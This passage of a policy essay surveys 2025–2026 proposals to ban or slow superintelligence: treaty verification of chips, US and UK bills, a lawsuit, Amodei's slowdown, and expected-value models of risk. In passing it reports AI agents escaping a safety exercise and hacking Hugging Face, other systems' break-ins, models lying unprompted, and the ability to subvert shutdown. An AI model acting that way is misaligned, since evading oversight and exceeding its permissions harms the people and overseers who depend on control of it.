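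Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing, because the treaty lets people keep using existing AI. Chips exchange much more data when training a model than when running one, so connecting them with slow cables could prevent training while still allowing people to run models. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the owner had described it accurately. Reliable monitoring built into the chips themselves may take two to five more years to develop. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

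This arrangement assumes that running existing models is fairly safe. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that models were not clearly capable of contributing much to building superintelligence. That judgement looks weaker now that AI agents write much of the code at leading companies. If a model could do AI research, inspectors would have to examine what people used it for, which is more intrusive than checking whether a data centre is training a new model.

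### Why a cap on computation is not enough

A fixed cap on training becomes weaker as algorithms improve, because developers learn to build equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues assume that the number needed falls threefold each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that it falls about sixfold. At that rate, two years after signing, a developer who obeyed the cap of 10^24 operations could train a model that would have required about 36 times as many at signing. At the slower rate, the multiple is nine.

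The limit of 16 chips would weaken in the same way. At signing, an unmonitored cluster of that size would need two years to train a model at the ceiling. After two years of sixfold gains a year, it could train an equally capable model in about 20 days. Officials would have to cut the limit to less than half a chip to restore the original delay. Continued progress would eventually make ordinary computers dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

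In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, counting the later stages of training, and that many used "considerably less". *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computation. A commenter replied that the largest models could still have used more, since Anthropic said only "most".

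The cap is still useful despite the disclosure, because 10^26 is still a hundred times the treaty's ceiling. The disclosure matters more for detecting cheating. By the treaty's figures, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about four months, and intelligence agencies could probably find a cluster that large. A cluster of 1,000 might escape detection, but would need more than three years. After one more sixfold improvement in algorithms, it could train a comparable model in about six and a half months.

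Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips, though they call this controversial and normally a bad idea. Their treaty would restrict work on making general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, on spreading training across scattered computers, and on designing or manufacturing better AI chips. An international office would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. No one could fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

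A single discovery can match years of gradual progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A few people with ordinary computers might find something similar, and inspectors would probably not notice. A ban on publication would at least slow the spread of such a discovery, but it would face legal challenges in the United States, where courts have never settled whether the government may treat nuclear secrets as classified from the moment a private individual thinks of them.

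Companies have discussed a different kind of limit that would not weaken as algorithms improved. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits using measurements such as pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but saw drawbacks in using loss alone. The score does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so a laboratory could build a more capable model while keeping its loss constant.

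### Inspectors, informers and two governments

Scher and colleagues describe inspection in more detail than Joy did. Under their treaty, a country that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council approved the request, the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Approval would require a consensus of the Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. The Soviet Union had a similar power over complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention.

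The treaty relies on spying and informers to make up for this. The United States and China would each use their intelligence agencies to verify compliance independently, and both would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum. Officials could interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to building the most advanced models. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and the research ban would apply to them too.

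Critics can object that this would subject scientists to lasting surveillance because of what they know. Scher and colleagues respond that governments already inspect nuclear facilities, restrict nuclear research and conduct extensive surveillance, including of their own citizens. They suggest narrow legal powers, shared international control and transparency to prevent abuse. These precedents show that governments can carry out such measures, but many people already object to them. China and the United States would also apply the treaty under very different legal systems, and it could be hard to tell whether the police were watching a researcher under the treaty or for political reasons.

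The treaty would also concentrate power in the two leading governments, the United States and China. They could amend it by mutual agreement, while other members could only make recommendations. Either could veto the technical agency's decisions. The two would check each other, which partly answers Ball's worry about unchecked power, but other countries would have little protection if they agreed.

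Scher and colleagues think the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might control an obedient superintelligence. Their confidence doesn't quite match an earlier assessment by two of the same researchers, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which compared four possible futures. It gave an international halt a medium risk of locking the world into harmful conditions such as global tyranny, and gave the same rating to a future in which governments regulate AI companies lightly, as they do today. It rated the halt much better on loss of control and misuse, so its case for a halt depends mostly on those dangers.

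### Countries outside the agreement

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived several countries acquiring nuclear weapons outside it, but Scher and colleagues think a ban on superintelligence could not survive even one country building it. Their treaty therefore includes restrictions on trade with countries that have not signed. Members would normally refuse to sell these countries AI chips or chip-making equipment, and would sell them other advanced chips only with approval. Access to chips would be one incentive to join. Many governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so the plan for Taiwan follows an existing arrangement under which it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

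A member could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. These terms are much harsher than those for leaving the Biological Weapons Convention. They are meant to stop a country from building up its computing power as a member and then leaving to use it. North Korea did something similar when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme.

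The treaty would let a member sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the data centre, but only as a last resort after sanctions and diplomacy had failed. Yudkowsky had written in Time that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The treaty forbids using force to take territory or overthrow a government, and an attacking country would have to publish its reasons and say when it would stop. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite include the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

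The strongest reason for worry is that a fairly small training run could set off an attack. Under the treaty's definitions, officials would assume that any unauthorised training above the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence. A government outside the treaty could therefore be attacked for training a model half as large as DeepSeek's V3. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but the Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far it allows a country to strike first.

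Members would also promise not to treat such strikes as acts of aggression. Countries outside the treaty would have made no such promise, and some might have nuclear weapons. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of war as low under an international halt but high in a world where rivals hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Members would still make that threat against countries that refused to join, so the treaty would be less dangerous than a general contest of sabotage only if nearly every country with large computing resources joined.

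### Six stages and the price

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once, so they sketch six stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and warn each other before large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, and in the fourth the full treaty would take effect. The fifth stage is for solving alignment and preparing society. In the sixth, superintelligence would be introduced safely, so the ban is meant to be temporary.

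The early stages would be useful even if the later ones never came, because warnings about large training runs could make one country less likely to mistake another's project for a threat. But the early stages would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. If algorithms kept improving during years of negotiation, more capable models would also already be in circulation when the ban began.

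Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would forgo some beneficial AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. Inspections might leak commercial or military secrets. They also concede that a hidden state project could defeat the treaty, and that leaders who suspected one would have to choose between trusting the treaty and building a superintelligence themselves. They do not estimate the value of the cures and economic growth that a long halt would delay, but they think a serious chance of extinction outweighs these losses.

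### Slowing down, or building only tools

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants companies to improve their models more slowly, instead of stopping, so that safety work can keep up, and adds that progress "will still seem fast". Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to check such a slowdown. Each company would log how it used all its computing power and publish the share that went to making models more capable. In their example, a company cuts that share from 66% to 20% and uses about half its computing power to serve customers. They concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. Such a slowdown would demand much less of companies than the treaty and would let them continue towards superintelligence.

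In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) would stop earlier than either Amodei or the treaty's definition of superintelligence suggests. He defines artificial general intelligence by three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). He thinks a system becomes dangerous when it has all three at or above the level of the best humans. Developers could still build "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of them, such as a narrow program that designs drugs brilliantly or a general assistant that depends on human direction.

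This distinction explains what people would keep more clearly than a number of operations does, but it is harder to enforce because each property is a matter of degree. In March 2025, Aguirre could describe existing systems as falling short on at least one property. Companies have since sold general-purpose agents that work for long periods with little supervision, so ordinary products now come close to his line. A customer can also make a tool more autonomous by connecting it to other software and telling it to continue without asking.

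Aguirre would therefore cap computation too, but for running AI systems as well as training them. A cap on operation could stop a company from running a permitted model at enormous speed or in vast numbers of copies, which the treaty would address mainly through monitoring. He would build some of these limits into the chips. Developers of systems that combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence would also face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm even if they had taken care. Makers of more limited systems would get legal protection. Liability gives companies a reason to build these limited systems instead, but lawsuits might be impossible after a large enough disaster, so the caps would have to prevent the worst outcomes.

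Aguirre also writes that even if developers solved alignment, superhuman AI could take over most economic activity, concentrate power in a few companies and become a "second species" that replaces people. He allows that humanity might one day choose to build such systems, once it has the knowledge and institutions to do so safely. He thinks countries could start now by overseeing computing power and adopting new liability rules, and negotiate international controls later. The treaty's central ban would achieve little unless the United States and China adopted it together.

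## The bills of 2026 to ban superintelligence

In 2026 legislators in Washington and London proposed national bans on superintelligence, under which their own country would stop first and then try to persuade other countries to do the same. Scher and colleagues had wanted the United States and China to halt together.

### Sanders's moratorium on data centres

On 25 March, Bernie Sanders, an independent U.S. senator from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed a long list of laws. Among other things, these laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the gains, and prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or opening without local consent. Congress would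 also have to end the moratorium expressly.

The bill's findings cite both of the Future of Life Institute's open letters and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe people out. Yet most of Sanders's conditions concern jobs, utility bills and pollution, and only the approval of products relates to extinction. A halt to construction is easy to check because large building sites are hard to hide. Companies could still keep training models in existing data centres, however, and better algorithms would let them get more from the same chips.

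The bill would also forbid exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without a comparable set of laws. Probably no country has one, and the United States would not have one either when the export ban began, so both China and US allies would lose access to American chips. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office recalled in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said early in 2026 that they would favour slowing down if others did too.

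### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence itself. That summer, more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic and Meta had admitted to break-ins by their own systems. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

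Sanders and Casar outline their bill in a short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal agency was running and had made rules for safe development. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means that the state dissolves them.

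The ban would be permanent, because the summary gives no condition for lifting it, although a later Congress could repeal it. In March, Sanders had quoted the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, including its two conditions for lifting a ban, scientific consensus and public buy-in. He and Casar dropped both in September, so someone could sign the *Statement* and still consider their bill too strict. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is a weaker claim than saying it should be permanent.

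The pause on advanced AI is a moratorium, and its length would depend largely on the administration in office. A president who disliked it could shorten it by appointing a head of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence who quickly wrote loose rules. Once the rules were in force, the department would license systems just below superintelligence. Developers would submit plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing a system, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also monitor advanced systems for dangerous abilities and supervise the removal of those abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

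The bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence everywhere, through international agreements, work with allies and export controls. The domestic ban would not depend on an international agreement. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory pause on those terms.

Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September, before it had a number. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, said it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on much weaker rules. They were still promoting it on 1 December. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

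### Would the ban cover AI already on sale?

In their summary, Sanders and Casar define a system as superintelligent if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. Because this definition includes systems that only match human performance, their ban would also cover artificial general intelligence.

Whether current products qualify depends on which humans they are compared with. Leading models already do better than most people at programming, translation and university mathematics, and the definition requires only "a broad range" of tasks, which is far short of all tasks. The general-purpose systems on sale in 2026 probably meet the definition if the comparison is with an ordinary adult. Measured against the best specialist in each field, they meet it in some fields but fall short in others, such as choosing and carrying out an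 open-ended research project. A prosecutor could also quote a developer's own statements. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

The definition also covers a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach human level. Developers often improve a finished model by connecting it to other software or giving it more time to work on a problem. A model just below human level could therefore fall under the ban because a customer might improve it in these ways.

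Sanders and Casar almost certainly did not intend to outlaw everyday chatbots. Casar said the pause would not apply to all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. A ban that covered today's leading models would also leave the new department with little advanced AI to license. A court might therefore read the definition narrowly. But the bill carries a penalty of 20 years in prison, and American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

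The sponsors have described the ban in other ways too. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office dated 3 September, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence" or could overthrow governments. Cappelletti and Roll Call describe the version unveiled three weeks later as covering AI that exceeds human ability. The sponsors may have removed the word "match", or reporters may have simplified the text. Removing it would help with Astra and its rivals, but the law would still need to specify which people an AI must exceed, and at which tasks.

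Casar also drew attention to a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which could affect current products even if the main definition did not. These include the capacity to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. Any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request, and researchers have caught models lying unprompted. Without a threshold for how well or how often a system deceives, the ban would cover nearly every language model. The release of 3 September listed the ability to subvert shutdown commands as a ground for banning a system, but under the summary, the department would supervise the removal of that ability. A developer might therefore have to destroy a model under the release's version, but would have to repair it under the summary's.

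### A British definition based on power

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a similar bill in the House of Commons on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Parliament lists it as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, and its stated purpose is to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems".

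The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, ControlAI's full draft, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare machines with people. An earlier amendment that Sobel backed, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covered only systems that could act autonomously, escape human oversight, upset international stability and compromise national security. Of these conditions, the bill keeps only the threat to national security, so it could cover an obedient system controlled by a hostile state.

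The American and British definitions would treat some hypothetical systems quite differently.

| Hypothetical system | Sanders and Casar's summary | ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant that equals an ordinary professional at most desk work but could not threaten a state | Banned if "human" means an ordinary professional | Allowed, though some ways of improving it would be crimes |
| A specialised hacking program that could disable police and military networks | Banned only if it could disempower humanity or undermine the US government | Banned |
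| A machine that beats everyone at everything and obeys its owner | Banned | Banned if it could overpower the authorities, whatever its owner wants |

ControlAI's definition suits a law about national security and would exclude most current products. It is no easier to test, because nobody can safely find out whether a system could defeat the army. The draft therefore relies on precursors, the ingredients and early signs of superintelligence. One is computing power, and suppliers would have to record who bought it and why. Four others are skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology, each with little human direction. Deliberately making a model materially better at any of these skills would be a crime punishable by up to life in prison.

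A company that trained AI to probe its clients' computer systems for weaknesses might commit this crime, since the same skill would let the AI break in without permission. The draft says that intending to produce benefits is no defence. Developers would also have to worry about accidental improvements, because general training in programming tends to make a model better at hacking. If that happened, a court would presume that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence, and would then ask whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead.

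The remaining precursor is automated AI research, which the draft would ban outright. Leading companies already use AI agents for a growing share of their research, so the clause would affect current work. They could keep some of it by having a person approve the aims, designs and methods before each important stage. The clause is one of the more practical parts of the draft, because it is easier for an inspector to check who approved an experiment than to check whether a model could overthrow a government.

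The draft would fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever is more, and courts would order the destruction of the models involved. Inspectors could test an AI system without letting its owner watch. Ministers could order a company to stop work for six months at a time even if it had broken no law. The ban would not apply to work done wholly abroad, but it would apply if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in Britain. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a model designed there and trained in an American data centre could fall under the ban.

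Like the American ban, this one sets no condition under which it would end. When judging whether a developer was reckless, a court would have to disregard extra precautions meant to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than prevent one, so a laboratory that had found a reliable way to control such a system would get no credit for it. The clause that punishes developers for ignoring the required precautions refers to the wrong subsection, so the draft still needs legal work.

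### The letter to Burnham and the second reading

Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it. The signatories included 15 former ministers, the former head of the civil service Robin Butler, and members of the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement.

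The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. It had already said that it was exploring narrower action on national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). A month later it still had not decided how far its rules should go or which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (The News International, 2026) reported that Parliament's human rights committee wanted a general AI law with statutory oversight.

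Sobel's bill had little chance of passing without the government's support. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law but does not guarantee time to debate it. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November. On those Fridays, bills like Sobel's wait behind others that have priority, and if time runs out, a single MP can stop one from going forward by shouting "Object".

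MPs probably did not debate the bill that day. On 19 November Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, led a debate on regulating advanced AI, which Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, called the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. If so, there was no debate six days earlier. But "first" may be wrong, because Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had announced one for 26 October. Lake wanted the government to restrict superintelligent AI, make binding rules for the most powerful systems and use the G20 presidency to seek international controls.

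Sobel seems to have expected to influence ministers more than to change the law. He wrote that the bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". More than 125 parliamentarians had by then backed ControlAI's broader call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. The bill had some success by that standard. Burnham still refused to support a ban, but he described Britain as "uniquely positioned" to broker international cooperation.

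### A lawsuit against five companies

On 12 November the consumer-rights group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

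Those warnings are good evidence that the companies know about the danger, but they do not establish that building AI is an unfair business practice. Private plaintiffs who sue under California's main unfair competition law must also show that they have lost money or property, which is hard to do for a catastrophe that has not happened. A court order would bind only the five defendants, whereas Sanders and Casar's bill would apply to every developer in the country.

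### Amodei's alternative

Amodei has asked for progressively stronger rules without endorsing a ban. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. By September he also wanted companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

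Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee, much as some bank supervisors do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This answers an old objection to pauses, that nobody would know how to use the time. It also suggests that a ban on advanced models, if it came too early, could leave researchers with models too weak to learn much from, although a government could stop companies from building stronger models and still let researchers study the existing ones.

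In November Amodei set out principles for a law, including "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes careful developers can make it safe. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. A company that makes its money from AI is poorly placed to make that judgement alone, and evaluators with no power to stop a project would only partly solve the problem.

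Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September plan. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown binding on every company would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead. Amodei's proposals could still be right, and he wants governments to make them compulsory, but his interest in the outcome is a good reason for someone else to decide how fast AI is developed.

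Casar said that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". After Amodei's second essay, Casar repeated that Congress had to ban AI too powerful for people to control. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes safety specialists who thought Amodei's law would still allow dangerous progress. The two sides differ mainly over whether anyone can make superintelligence safe. A slowdown may be enough if careful developers can do this, but otherwise it only delays the disaster.

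### Trump, Xi and Guterres

On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a milder one, the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal agency would publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". President Trump opposed the aim of Sanders and Casar's bill, telling the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and rejecting what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

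That week Trump received China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington, and the two governments set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). An obedient superintelligence would satisfy China's wording. The channel resembles the early stages of Scher and colleagues' plan, in which the two countries exchange warnings, but neither leader has proposed limits on what anyone may build.

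Sanders had urged Trump to seek a ban in these talks. He told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had been able to negotiate a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Their 1987 treaty eliminated a class of missiles and allowed each side to inspect the other's bases, which gives reason to hope that rivals can make a deal. But both countries already had the missiles and kept many other nuclear weapons, whereas Sanders was asking today's rivals to forgo something that each hopes will give it a decisive advantage.

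On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Such a framework could include a ban on superintelligence, but governments could also manage the risks by regulating AI.

### Resilience instead of a ban

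In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI and public policy, instead recommend reforming institutions. They call societal resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations, which change slowly, than on AI's abilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence will follow.

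Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* had argued for resilience, on the grounds that restricting who can have powerful AI fails as soon as one dangerous model gets out. Protections closer to the target work no matter who built the model. An email filter, for instance, can stop a fraudulent message whether a criminal wrote it with a licensed American model, an illegal copy or no AI at all. Resilience would also be useful if a ban on superintelligence succeeded, since criminals could misuse the weaker systems that remained legal.

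Slow adoption offers less protection against AI that acts without permission. A hospital may take years to introduce a new system, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have to wait for anyone to adopt them. The company recovered with little lasting damage, as advocates of resilience would hope. Amodei fears that the next attack could be far worse, and supporters of a ban fear one that nobody survives. Because resilience depends on surviving the early failures, it is a good defense against fraud and most cyberattacks but a poor one against extinction.

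Governments could pursue both policies to some extent. ControlAI's draft would require ministers to plan how to keep the government and essential services running if somebody built a superintelligence, and to rehearse those plans every six months. But the two policies conflict over computer security. Defenders increasingly use AI to find flaws in software before attackers do, and they benefit when it gets better at working alone. Under ControlAI's draft, a developer who deliberately improved that ability could go to prison for life.

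## Whether "never" needs an ethic of limits or only a risk estimate

The American and British bills of 2026 would ban superintelligence with no condition for lifting the ban, although their sponsors justify it by the danger of superintelligence. Most others who have asked for restraint because of a danger have wanted the restraint to end once the danger was gone.

| Call or case | Duration | Main ground |
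|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until scientists had assessed or contained the hazards | Risk |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Six months | Risk |
| Mirror bacteria | Until strong evidence shows that the danger is small | Risk |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Until scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it | Risk and consent |
| Draft treaty | Unlimited in the text, though the drafters hope to lift the ban | Risk |
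| Biological Weapons Convention | Permanent | Risk and moral repugnance |
| Bills of 2026 | Permanent | Risk |
| Joy's essay | Not stated | Risk and an ethic of limits |
| McKibben's *Enough* | Permanent | Ethic of limits |

A technology's danger can justify a permanent ban when people give up little, as with biological weapons. Supporters of superintelligence say people would give up a great deal by never building it, and the case for "never" depends partly on whether the supporters are right.

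### When building beats never building

Let *V* be the value of a world that never builds superintelligence, *G* the extra value if people build it and it goes well, and *p* the chance that building it causes a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value. The expected value of building is (1 − *p*)(*V* + *G*), which is greater than *V* when *p* is below *G*/(*V* + *G*). If success doubles the value of the world (*G* = *V*), the threshold is 50%. If *G* is nine times *V*, the threshold rises to 90%.

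The same rule applies to the one-player version of the race that Roussel and colleagues studied. In the terms used here, its 15% risk is too high if the world is already worth more than about 5.7 times what superintelligence would add.

A 90% threshold looks reckless, and it results partly from several assumptions. The formula values a gamble at its average result, adds everyone's gains and losses together, and treats no outcome as worse than nothing. It also compares building now only with never building, which leaves out the option of waiting.

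Suppose that ten years of research would cut the risk from 20% to 5%. Building now secures 80% of the prize (*V* + *G*) on average. Building in ten years secures 95% of what remains of it after the delay. Waiting is better if the delay reduces the prize by less than about 16%, or roughly 1.7% a year. This net loss includes the people who die in the meantime and any disasters that a superintelligence would have prevented, minus the value of ten more years of ordinary life.

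Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that the best time to deploy AGI is when the proportional gain in safety from waiting has slowed to the rate at which other dangers threaten humanity. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble under this rule. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk.

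A risk estimate can therefore easily support "not yet", because even a moderate danger is worth reducing if delay does little harm. It supports "never" only if the risk will always stay above the threshold. Someone who wants a permanent ban can argue that it will, or that *G* is small. They can also reject the calculation and say that nobody has the right to take the gamble.

### If the gains have a ceiling

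In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth, given that each extra dollar adds less to their well-being than the last. He valued a year of an average American's life at about six times that person's annual consumption.

In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year it is used. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, people should use the AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer and run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling, they should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. At a yearly risk of 2%, they should not use it at all under either assumption.

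Jones then modelled a one-time gamble, taken when people adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. A higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster, and when γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling.

| Value of γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
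| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the middle column, unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1% when γ is 2, which means that *G* is about 8% of *V*. In the last column, Jones assumes that AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The justified risks there are much higher because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

Giving more weight to the distant future lowers one of these results and raises the other. When γ is 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a longer and more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. The 91% figure is partly due to the assumption that the birth rate stays the same while people live longer, which makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed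 number of births, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

Narrower AI could also make *G* smaller. When *G* is nine times *V*, the threshold is 90%. If safe, specialised tools could deliver eight-ninths of that gain, the world without superintelligence would be worth 9*V*, and superintelligence would add only one more *V*. The threshold would then fall to 10%. This is the best defence of the claim that people can have the cures without building superintelligence, but it depends on how much the tools can do.

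A ceiling on the gains makes a long wait easier to justify. It does not justify never building, because someone who accepts a risk of up to 7% still has a reason to build once the risk falls to 3%.

### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

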